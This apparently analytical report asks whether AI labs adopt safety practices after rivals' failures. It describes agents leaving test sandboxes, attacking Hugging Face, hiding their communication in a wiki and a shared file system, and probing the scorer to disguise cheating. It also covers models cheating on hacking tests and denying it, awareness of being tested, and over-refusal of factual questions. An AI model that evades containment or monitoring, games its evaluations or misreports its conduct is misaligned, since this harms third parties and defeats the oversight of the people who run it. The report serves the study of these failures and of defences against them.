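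Grok's influence is most plausible in the wording of the ban. Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) explains that the ban covers both systems sold for making such images and systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent them. Grok is a general chatbot, so a law against only purpose-built undressing apps would not have covered it. The requirement for safety measures covers Grok and any other general system that can produce such images. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards. To offer image tools in Europe, Google, OpenAI and Meta must therefore have the kind of safeguard that Grok lacked.

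### What reached the other labs

It is unclear whether those three companies tightened their own image tools because of Grok. Their tools may have had the same problem. Australia's online safety regulator said that other authorities had identified similar patterns involving Grok "and other generative AI tools" (Tech Policy Press' *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X*). But Gemini, at least, was already refusing to make realistic pictures of identifiable people in August 2024. If it behaved the same way in February 2026 as in November 2025, that could mean either that Google ignored the scandal or that it was already blocking what Grok allowed.

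Only tests run both before and after January could have distinguished these possibilities. A test started now would be too late, because any new safeguard it found could be a response to the European ban. So there is no good evidence that other labs copied xAI's patches, and little reason to expect that they did, since those patches were late and incomplete.

Criticism from competitors mainly affected xAI itself. It may have led xAI to publish its first model card sooner, and it made the norm of publishing cards more explicit for all labs. After the sexualized images, the law had the widest reach. The ban is at step 5 on the five-step scale for every company that offers such tools in Europe, including companies that had done nothing wrong and may have to change very little.

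The effect of the EU's ban on AI nudification tools will depend on enforcement, as it did with rules for the chemical and nuclear industries. Nine of the biggest undressing sites were still online on the day the ban began to apply, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). A week earlier, 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, according to *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The ban is easier to enforce against large companies with offices and customers in Europe than against anonymous websites, so it may change general chatbots like Grok more than the undressing apps it is named after.

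## Case history: models that left their test environments in 2026

Anthropic said publicly that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its July 2026 search of old test records. This is the clearest documented case of one lab's failure leading a competitor to look for the same fault in its own work. Outsiders couldn't tell whether any other lab checked its image tools because of Grok. The Anthropic case involved failures in internal tests, so it is better evidence of how labs run their research than of how they run public chatbots.

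OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The models reached the internet from computers that should have had no access to it, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own network and parts of Hugging Face.

### Nine weeks of disclosures

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole attack to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, but the company did not yet know whose they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Three days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible.

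| Date in 2026 | Event | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face reports an intrusion by unknown AI agents | Its own report |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that the agents were its own | Its own statement |
| July 23 | Anthropic begins searching its records and halts its cybersecurity tests | Its own report, a week later |
| July 30 | Anthropic reports three incidents, the earliest from April | Its own report |
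| August 4 | The UK AI Security Institute reports 19 unsanctioned actions by models it was testing; OpenAI reports another break-in | Their own reports |
| August 5 | Meta confirms that one of its models hacked another company | A news site had the story |
| August 7 | News spreads that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot left a test environment | The firm testing the model |
| September 18 | Google confirms that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May | A newspaper had the story |

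Anthropic found enough on the first day of its search to stop all its cybersecurity tests, and by the next day it had identified the three incidents. They involved six of the 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. Before that, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of such records after the fact. A random sample of 1 percent would have had a chance of

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6 percent

of including any of the six. Without a reason to search everything, the company could easily have gone on missing them.

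A lab can search its transcripts in good faith, publish what it finds and still miss a serious incident, as Anthropic did. In August, while collecting transcripts for outside investigators, the company found a set of runs that its first full scan had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further case as serious.

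### The testing company that the labs shared

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests that an outside company, Irregular, built. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew this until Anthropic's search. Anthropic informed Irregular on July 27, and Irregular says it notified all relevant labs in late July, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

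OpenAI, Meta and Google then each reported an incident in one of Irregular's tests. In OpenAI's, a model broke into a real website that happened to have the same name as the fictional company it was supposed to attack. Axios pointed out in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* that this closely resembled one of Anthropic's incidents.

OpenAI's failure probably led Anthropic to search, Anthropic's search alerted Irregular, and Irregular alerted the other labs, including OpenAI. The dates fit this sequence, though Irregular might have found the other cases through its own investigation. Meta and Google may have learned of their incidents from Irregular rather than from searches of their own.

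None of the older industries had such a clear example of a fault coming to light through a shared supplier. A supplier can warn its customers privately, so this doesn't depend on publicity. But Irregular could warn them only about its own tests, so Google would not have learned from its notice whether a model could break out of the environments that Google had built.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was slower to learn. Willison quotes its report, which dates the incidents to July 25–28, beginning four days after OpenAI's disclosure. Yet the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. In 122 attempts at two hacking exercises, it counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no harm. It then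 began building network controls and monitoring that can block an agent before it reaches an outside system.

### Which labs disclosed their incidents

Anthropic urged other labs to carry out similar reviews. Some of them had incidents to report, but they did not all volunteer them.

Meta confirmed its incident after the news site The Information reported it. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta's explanation that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave the model internet access. According to The Information, the model also altered the other company's internal environment.

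Google knew about its incidents in July but said nothing publicly until the *Wall Street Journal* contacted it about seven weeks later. It said it had not considered public disclosure necessary because Gemini had done no harm and had stopped each time it recognized a real company. Google had made sure the three companies knew. Anthropic had faced almost the same choice when one of its three models also stopped after recognizing that its target was real, and it published that incident with the others.

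OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack within a day of finding its own role, but it was slower to disclose other incidents. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about agents that had taken over a wiki and used it to exchange messages. Outside researchers made that case public. Later in September, some of them also reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of shared code, in May. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and found that OpenAI's agents had been active there too.

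xAI and Microsoft should be recorded as missing data. A company that searched and found nothing has little reason to announce it, and one that found something may have made the same choice as Google. Microsoft did publish a draft code of conduct for its own models on September 14, which would forbid them to resist being shut down or to hide their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). The draft covers future models and doesn't show whether Microsoft checked its past tests.

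Moonshot's case is different because its model, Kimi K3, hacked nobody. *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the model went online during a cybersecurity test and copied the answers from a public website. Frontier Security, which ran the test, blamed the model's lack of guardrails, while the UK institute blamed the firm's test setup, according to Callahan's *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* (2026). Because anyone can download Kimi K3 and run tests whose records Moonshot never sees, the company could not carry out a review as complete as Anthropic's.

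### Pauses and new controls

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their training, which costs a lab much more than searching old records. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company moved staff to security and safety work during the pause. On August 26, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

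OpenAI's first repairs were evidently not enough, because a research model then gained limited internet access. The company paused again from September 20 to October 1, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models.

In August, OpenAI also set a rule that staff must pause any activity that triggers its most severe monitoring alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The 35 seconds covers only carrying out the order, so people may still spend half an hour deciding whether to give it. OpenAI had also cut off frontier training from the live internet and set its strongest models to test their own containment continually. It now requires a review before a model moves from research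 to use by staff, and another before release.

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its internal tests. It also stopped the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. By August 31 it had resumed most of that training, with a new program that monitors for attempts to leave the environment.

Anthropic had done something similar to OpenAI's pause before either lab's incidents became known, so it may not have been copying OpenAI. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month because the tasks were letting models earn rewards by cheating, and it set aside more than 10 percent of them until staff had fixed them. That month it also began a company-wide security effort that took about 150 engineers away from product work.

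Anthropic's explanation of its other changes is better evidence of learning. Its own incidents had shown that it relied too heavily on one safeguard, the configuration of the test environment, so it added real-time monitoring and clearer limits in its prompts. It said OpenAI's disclosure had made clear that it should also strengthen the environment itself. None of Anthropic's models had broken out of a sealed environment, so its own incidents had not exposed this weakness. Anthropic had already been using its models to look for such weaknesses, so the disclosure probably sped up existing work.

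Anthropic also turned parts of the Hugging Face attack into simulated tests for its own models and thanked OpenAI for sharing the details. Some of those details were not available at first. Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, AI executives were pressing the company to release more, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI promised a technical report. Anthropic's use of the details is consistent with the research on airlines and banks, which suggested that firms learn from detailed accounts of failures.

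The rules that Anthropic now asks outside testers to follow may also affect other labs, because a tester that works for several labs may find it simplest to follow the same rules for all of them. The rules apply to every organization that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. By default, a test must run without internet access. Testers should confirm beforehand that the task is solvable, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for solutions elsewhere. Prompts should say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", since a model may treat a false statement about its surroundings as evidence that everything it finds is simulated.

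So far, only Anthropic's own account indicates that these measures have become a standing practice, or step 4.

### Missed warnings and limited investigations

OpenAI had several chances to stop the attack before it began. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission and one agent exchanging messages with others through a shared file system. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Staff traced the alert to the agents but decided the test could continue.

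In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. The leaders handling the outage did not understand the significance of what colleagues had seen in May. The agents soon found another way to communicate.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both protected their products better than the tests they used to check whether those products were dangerous. OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for misconduct, but it was not running such monitoring on these tests. The company calculates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Anthropic's security work that spring covered training and employees' use of AI agents but largely missed evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran.

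Two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behavior at OpenAI's request. They had about 1,300 transcripts and found that some 1,200 agents had used the message system, of which 700 joined the attack. They also corrected a common explanation of the motive. Press accounts had described an attempt to steal the test's answers, but the agents had worked out how to produce answers within hours. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. (They were mistaken about OpenAI's version of the scoring, which did not check how they had obtained an answer.)

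*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes its own limits. OpenAI defined the relevant period as July 7–13, which left out both the earlier warnings and the later intrusion into its own systems. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI also excluded the quality of the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The investigators took no payment, but they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. They could therefore explain much of what the agents did but not whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

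Anthropic gave METR broader access, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and permission for employees to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. Anthropic was already talking to METR on July 30, four weeks before the OpenAI investigation came out, so it was not simply copying a completed investigation. According to The Decoder, METR had been urging AI companies to log such incidents and submit the worst to independent investigation. It had documented dozens more incidents across all the major companies. METR has an interest in a process that would give it a larger role, but that doesn't mean the labs could investigate as well on their own.

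Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted to go beyond voluntary access with a law requiring companies to publish what their engineers asked an agent to do and what it did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Forlini noted that OpenAI's report did not include the prompt it had given the agents, so outsiders still can't judge how much the instructions contributed to the breach.

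### Faulty tests or misaligned models

The labs disagreed about whether the incidents revealed a fault in the tests or in the models. If someone had merely left an internet connection open, other labs could protect themselves by checking their connections. But if the models would do harm to finish a task, the same behavior could appear wherever a model has access to real systems.

On July 30, Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure. Its models had been told in their instructions that everything was simulated, and in their written reasoning they often described real targets as part of the exercise. The company listed several differences from OpenAI's case, including that its models had used an open connection instead of breaking out. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on that point. The difference was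 real, but it also suited Anthropic, since stressing how systems differ can limit the spread of blame.

Anthropic later withdrew that judgment. In its longer assessment, it concluded that the models had shown recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

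Some of the evidence came from replays of the incidents, in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from a chosen point in the transcript and changed what it saw. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but its behavior hardly changed. It stopped only when it saw unambiguous signs that they were real. The replays also weakened the most reassuring result of July. Anthropic had pointed out that its newest model stopped by itself, but in most replays that model continued the attack.

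The results were mixed. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized its target as a real company and assumed the exercise included it. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, which suggests clearer instructions would have helped. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their rate may not predict what they would do to real targets.

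The UK institute replayed its own incident and reported in October that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. When researchers asked the model separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. This supports Anthropic's revised view, because the institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so an accidental connection could not explain the attacks.

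OpenAI attributed its incident to training that had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting faults in their environments, and to tests that lacked the safeguards of its public products. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce its models' tendency to attack the systems around them more than a hundredfold. That finding is good news for users, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in publicizing it. The company also called the attack a "warning shot" for the world, which presented its own failure as a problem for everyone.

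Meta and Google gave the shortest accounts. Meta blamed Irregular's misconfiguration and said that its incident involved neither an escape nor a sophisticated attack. Google emphasized that Gemini had stopped. Both explanations are plausible, but Anthropic's first account was similar, and the company revised it only after weeks of further work. The revised account deserves more weight than the original because it was less flattering to Anthropic. But Anthropic was arguing for slower AI development at the time, and evidence of a serious problem with no ready solution supports that argument.

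### What spread and how far it transfers

| Practice | Who adopted it | Evidence that another lab's failure contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Search of old test records | Anthropic | Strong, because Anthropic named OpenAI's disclosure |
| Stronger isolation of tests | OpenAI, Anthropic | Fairly strong, though Anthropic had begun similar work |
| Stricter checks on outside testers | Anthropic | Weak, because it had its own incidents with Irregular |
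| Monitoring that can stop a test | OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK institute | Weak, because each had its own incident |
| Outside investigation | OpenAI, Anthropic | Moderate, because METR was urging all labs to accept it |
| Pauses in training | OpenAI, Anthropic | Weak, because Anthropic had frozen changes in April |

OpenAI and Irregular were also preparing a white paper on how to contain models during tests, and Google said it had worked with its testing partner on changes. Anthropic followed OpenAI in disclosing voluntarily, but Google did not. No other lab is known to have adopted OpenAI's central halting system or its review before staff use.

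Anthropic's search began about a month before Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack, so legal pressure can't explain it. Legal pressure may have contributed to later measures. European rules on reporting serious incidents put limited pressure on the labs because they cover models on the market, and the main model in the attack was internal.

The search was unusually easy. Anthropic had complete records of its tests and could use AI to read them. It also knew what to look for, because few people would dispute that breaking into a stranger's computer is a failure. A lab reviewing its chatbot for flattery would have to decide how much praise is too much and examine private conversations.

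Ease of searching is only part of the explanation. Meta could have found the passages on flirting with children by reading its own chatbot rules, but left them in place after the lawsuit against Character.AI. Correcting those passages meant restricting a product, while Anthropic could close an internet connection without affecting its customers. Labs may therefore be more likely to review themselves after a publicized failure when the likely fix affects only research. The training pauses are partial evidence against this because they delayed future products, but by then both labs had found serious failures of their own.

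### Joint safety work and antitrust law

By September, labs were discussing whether to slow down together. Some of Anthropic's leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter calling for coordination, and the company wanted the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" as soon as possible. OpenAI and Musk also called for slower development. Platformer reported that METR's findings had added to the debate over whether lawmakers should help create such a mechanism.

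Antitrust law makes this difficult because it restricts agreements between competitors, including agreements to limit what they produce. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that labs could discuss safety. Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, by then called SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. If statements of support alone can bring a lawsuit, a lab's lawyers may advise against even cooperation that is much less ambitious than a slowdown. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views on the matter. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

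The legal risk probably differs between kinds of safety work. A joint pause would directly limit what the labs offer, while a common rule for sealing test environments would mainly limit how they do research. The labs had also found ways to share lessons without an agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic published their findings for anyone to use, Irregular warned its customers, and Anthropic set conditions for its own testers. The planned white paper could extend this approach if Irregular applied it to every lab it works for. The labs would not have to promise each other anything, but a lab that disliked the rules could take its tests elsewhere.

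## Tests that compare several companies' models

Other companies' announcements after a publicized failure show what they intend to do. Finding out whether their models behave differently requires testing the models, ideally with the same prompts before and after the failure.

If the failure created an industry norm, test scores for the behavior involved should improve at the other firms, and the gap between the best and worst firm should narrow. If only the failing firm improves, it has patched its own problem without creating a norm. Analysts need to check the other firms' scores separately, because the failing firm often starts with the worst score and can narrow the gap by itself. For example, if its chatbot gives dangerous answers in 60 percent of tests and four other firms' chatbots each do so in 20 percent, the failing firm can close the 40-point gap by cutting its own rate to 20 percent,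 even if the other firms change nothing.

A new law can also narrow the gap between companies, and so can a test that is easy for every recent model. Checking for convergence is therefore better for ruling out a norm than for proving that a failure created one.

Hardly any researchers have tested several companies' models both before and after a scandal. Researchers usually compare old and new versions afterward instead, since companies keep many older models available to developers for a time.

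### Replies to users in crisis

Chatbots from different companies now almost always suggest outside help when a user first mentions suicide. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. Each opened with one of 15 statements that clinicians had written. A language model judged that the first reply pointed the user to outside help, such as a crisis line or a friend, in 99.7 percent of conversations.

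Referring users to help looks like a norm, and it extends to Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose chatbots were not at the center of the 2025 scandals. But California has required companion chatbots to make such referrals since January 2026, and OpenAI was already training its models to direct people to help in 2023. The law, or habits that predate the scandals, may therefore explain the practice better than the scandals do. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study in which Santos and colleagues assessed six models. The models already showed many of the behaviors that clinicians wanted, though few offered practical support or kept the conversation open.

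The chatbots differed more once the user declined help. In Nepal and colleagues' script, the user refused each referral, up to ten times, and the researchers counted how many refusals it took before a chatbot stopped recommending outside help. The average was about 3.5, but individual chatbots ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In all five product lines where the researchers tested two consecutive versions, the newer one stopped after fewer refusals. The number fell by about half in OpenAI's two lines.

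Claude Opus 5.5 asked about the user's safety in every reply after a refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 2 percent of its replies. Nepal and colleagues say it is unclear how persistent a chatbot should be, so the lower score is not necessarily worse. The companies have converged on the first referral, which is named in the law, but not on what should follow it.

*DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 models on 718 crisis conversations written by clinicians and counselors. In 35.3 percent of the conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, it still omitted a step that the clinicians had specified, such as naming the right crisis service. The best model omitted a step in 15.9 percent.

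*Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports how often models directly answered questions about suicide that clinicians had rated as medium risk. GPT-5, which OpenAI released weeks before Adam Raine's parents sued the company, did so 61.9 percent of the time. Its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did so 68.7 and 66.1 percent of the time, so OpenAI's models did not become more reticent on these questions after the lawsuit. Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered directly only 12.8 percent of the time. Some direct answers may be useful, so a lower rate does not necessarily mean a safer model.

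Transluce, a nonprofit, found broader evidence of improvement by simulating more than 50,000 conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that it scored dozens of models (77 versions, according to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots*) on 14 behaviors and found recent ones far less likely to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. But most models would still help with a farewell note or a story about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent, sometimes while urging the user to seek support.

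### A before-and-after comparison of three companies

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested old and new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same script. In November and December 2025, the researchers sent each model 30 messages, one a day, from an invented user who is isolated, short of sleep and gradually becoming psychotic. The user's delusions come to include the AI. Four psychology students rated every reply on a four-point scale, from naively going along with the user to consistently treating the ideas as possible signs of illness.

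The table shows the number of days on which the median rating was at the top of the scale. For each company, it compares a model released before the Raine lawsuit of August 2025 with a later one.

| Company | Earlier model | Days of 30 | Later model | Days of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 6 | GPT-5.1 Instant | 10 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 8 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 |
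| Mean | | 4.7 | | 11.0 |
| Range | | 0 to 8 | | 2 to 21 |

All three companies improved. The mean still rises from 4 days to 11.5 without OpenAI, which had faced both the lawsuit and the scandal over flattery, so the result doesn't look like a fix at one company. But a shared norm should have narrowed the gap between companies, and the gap more than doubled, from 8 days to 19. Anthropic accounts for most of the improvement. The conclusion is the same with Anthropic's Sonnet models, which went from 0 days to 22.

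These figures come from a single conversation with each model, so another run could easily change them by a few days. A higher count isn't always better. Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the user as ill from the third day, when the symptoms were still mild, which Sterna and colleagues call premature. Models that recognized illness also didn't always respond protectively. Claude Opus 4.5 advised the user on 23 days to take a break from chatbots, but GPT-5.1 Instant never did.

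### Flattery

The widest test found no decline in sycophancy across the industry, even though most leading labs began reporting on it within months of the GPT-4o episode. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including the leading models of September 2026. In each message, a user leaned one way on a decision, such as how to invest or how much money to give away. A Claude model then counted the arguments in each first reply for and against the user's leaning.

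Every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. Since 2024, the share of arguments supporting the user's side has fallen by an estimated 0.24 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Separate measures of flattery and agreement showed no significant trend either.

The method could have hidden some improvement. About 27 percent of the results contained no arguments on either side, and Conlon and Schwardmann counted those as evenly balanced. They also examined only first replies, but sycophancy tends to build up over a conversation. *FIGS* (2026) covers eight models from seven companies and 390 scenarios, and 94 percent of its cited failures came after the first reply.

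One-sided advice about an investment is also much milder than encouraging a delusion. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models for the more severe behavior, using 589 excerpts from the real conversations of 18 people who had suffered psychological harm while using chatbots. Each model wrote the next reply at successive points in an excerpt, and GPT-5.1 checked the replies for 16 behaviors.

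| OpenAI model, oldest first | Sycophantic behavior | Delusional behavior |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 21% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | About 21% | 15.6% |

OpenAI's rate of sycophancy returned to its level before GPT-4o, while delusional behavior fell well below its earlier level. Google's newer models were not reliably better than its older ones. Moore and colleagues advise against comparing companies because their models' release dates differ. But the trends within each company fit OpenAI correcting its own failure better than they fit labs adopting a shared norm.

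Current scores differ widely, even within one company. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) gives sycophancy rates for 17 models grouped by family: 40 percent for Mistral, 35 percent for Alibaba's Qwen, 12 percent for GPT and 11 percent for Gemini. Google's downloadable Gemma models scored 30 percent, so Google's two families differed much more than Gemini and GPT did.

When the *FIGS* researchers instructed the models to put accuracy first, all eight became less sycophantic. But seven of them also became significantly more likely to fail in the opposite direction by being cold or paternalistic to users who deserved support. A lab that used this quick fix after a flattery scandal would score better on a sycophancy test but might treat some users worse.

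### Sexualized images of real people

Reuters compared Grok with its competitors after X announced new limits on image editing in January 2026. Nine reporters asked Grok to alter photographs of people, often stating that the person had not consented or would be humiliated. Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts, according to Malwarebytes, and for 29 of 43 in a second round. Reuters gave identical or nearly identical prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every one (Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*).

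Grok's rate fell from 82 percent to 67 percent between the rounds. If the prompts were independent and nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten. The Independent noted that Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything.

The three competitors' refusals might suggest that they had tightened their tools after seeing xAI's troubles. Just before the Grok scandal, WIRED had reported that people were using Gemini and ChatGPT to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures (Mwende, 2025, *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*). Legal Service India says that simple, everyday requests were enough to do this. Within weeks, both products were refusing every request from Reuters.

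But the two reports involved different requests. The people in WIRED's story were trading techniques on Reddit, where users had more reason to post successes than failures. Reuters said in its requests that there was no consent, which gave the chatbots an obvious reason to refuse. Nobody is known to have given Gemini or ChatGPT the same prompts in both December and January, so the change in their answers could come entirely from the change in the requests.

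A later, larger study covers only xAI's Grok. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examines about 50,000 image conversations on X and finds that around 3 percent produced a sexualized image of someone without their consent. These images appeared throughout the period studied. Most of the requests were for small edits, such as more revealing clothes, and the targets included people who were not celebrities. A test that asks only for nudity would therefore miss much of the abuse at any company.

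### Competitors testing each other

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of a pilot in which each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. They used developer access and relaxed some of the usual external safeguards. Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it examined, including its own, except OpenAI's o3. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, which reduced their errors but made them less useful.

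A competitor can run tests that the other lab has never seen and so could not have trained its models to pass. It has the expertise that King and Lenox wanted from outside judges of the chemical industry, but not the neutrality, because each lab gains if the other looks worse. Publishing both sets of results together reduces that problem because each lab can expect scrutiny in return. The pilot was a single exchange between two companies, so it did not establish an industry norm. It could have given them a shared baseline for measuring later changes only if they repeated the same tests on new models.

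### Cheating in 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that all five models it tested on hacking exercises cheated at least some of the time (The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The institute used an automated monitor to find actions that were out of bounds or that the rules prohibited, and it treats the rates as lower limits because the monitor may have missed some cheating.

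Avoiding such shortcuts was evidently not yet an industry norm. When questioned afterward, the models often did not admit that they had cheated, as Axios also reported, and they called the cheating wrong less than half the time.

The gap of almost five points between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview shows that the models behaved differently but doesn't explain why. Anthropic's training may have discouraged cheating more effectively, or its model may have solved more of the exercises honestly and had less need to cheat. Results from a single date can't distinguish between these explanations, and two models are too few to draw many conclusions from about their companies' policies.

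The institute announced its results on July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face. If the institute repeats the same exercises on later models, these results could serve as a baseline for measuring how the labs responded.

### Objections to the tests

Old models are not always available for comparison. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, so a researcher who tests "GPT-4o" today is probably testing a less flattering version and will underestimate the improvement since April 2025. The models used for scoring can also become unavailable. Conlon and Schwardmann had to score the newest models they tested with a different version of Claude because Anthropic had retired the one they used first.

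Most of these tests also use developer access, which can lack the instructions and filters of the consumer app. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) criticizes existing crisis tests for this. OpenAI and Google raised similar objections when the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested how chatbots handle misinformation. OpenAI said the charity had not tested the typical ChatGPT experience, and Google said its website had done better on the same claims.

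If a model's score improves in tests run through developer access, the company has probably changed the model itself, which is a deeper change than adding a filter. If the score stays the same, the company may still have added safeguards to its app, since these tests would not detect features such as parental controls and age prediction.

Tests of consumer products nevertheless found some of the same weaknesses. Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe* describes an assessment of chatbots that Common Sense Media (2025) made that November, using teen accounts with parental controls where possible. The chatbots often gave appropriate, scripted answers to clear statements of distress, but their safeguards weakened in longer conversations.

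That pattern also suggests that companies train their models to pass familiar tests. A chatbot that reliably offers a crisis line may have learned how to pass the start of the test without learning how to help. Nepal and colleagues' script exposed this by continuing after the first referral. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymized patterns from real chats, which made its simulated users more realistic. Transluce plans to release its tools by the end of 2026. Other researchers could then repeat the test on every new model, but the labs could also train their models on it.

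Finally, a model may behave better because it recognizes a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behavior, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16 percent of samples, down from 43 percent for an early GPT-5.5 version. Forkast reports Apollo's warning that the model might be less aware of tests or might only be showing its awareness less. If newer models recognize tests more often, some of their apparent improvement is not real. Conlon and Schwardmann checked for one form of this problem by removing a sentence that told their chatbot it was in a study. The share of supporting arguments fell only from 64.3 to 62.0 percent, so test recognition probably matters less for everyday advice than for hacking exercises.

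### Which comparisons survive

The most reliable comparisons are between versions of one company's model on an identical test. Two research teams, using different scripts and scoring, made this comparison for OpenAI and both found that its newer models handled delusions better. The evidence that Anthropic's models improved is weaker because it comes from a single script by Sterna and colleagues, but the change was large and appeared in several models.

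Conlon and Schwardmann's finding of a flat trend in sycophancy is also reliable, at least for first replies through developer access, because no single company or model could produce that trend across 102 models. It is evidence against the idea that the GPT-4o episode made the whole industry less sycophantic in ordinary advice. The Reuters test shows a gap between Grok and three competitors in early 2026, but it doesn't show that the competitors had changed.

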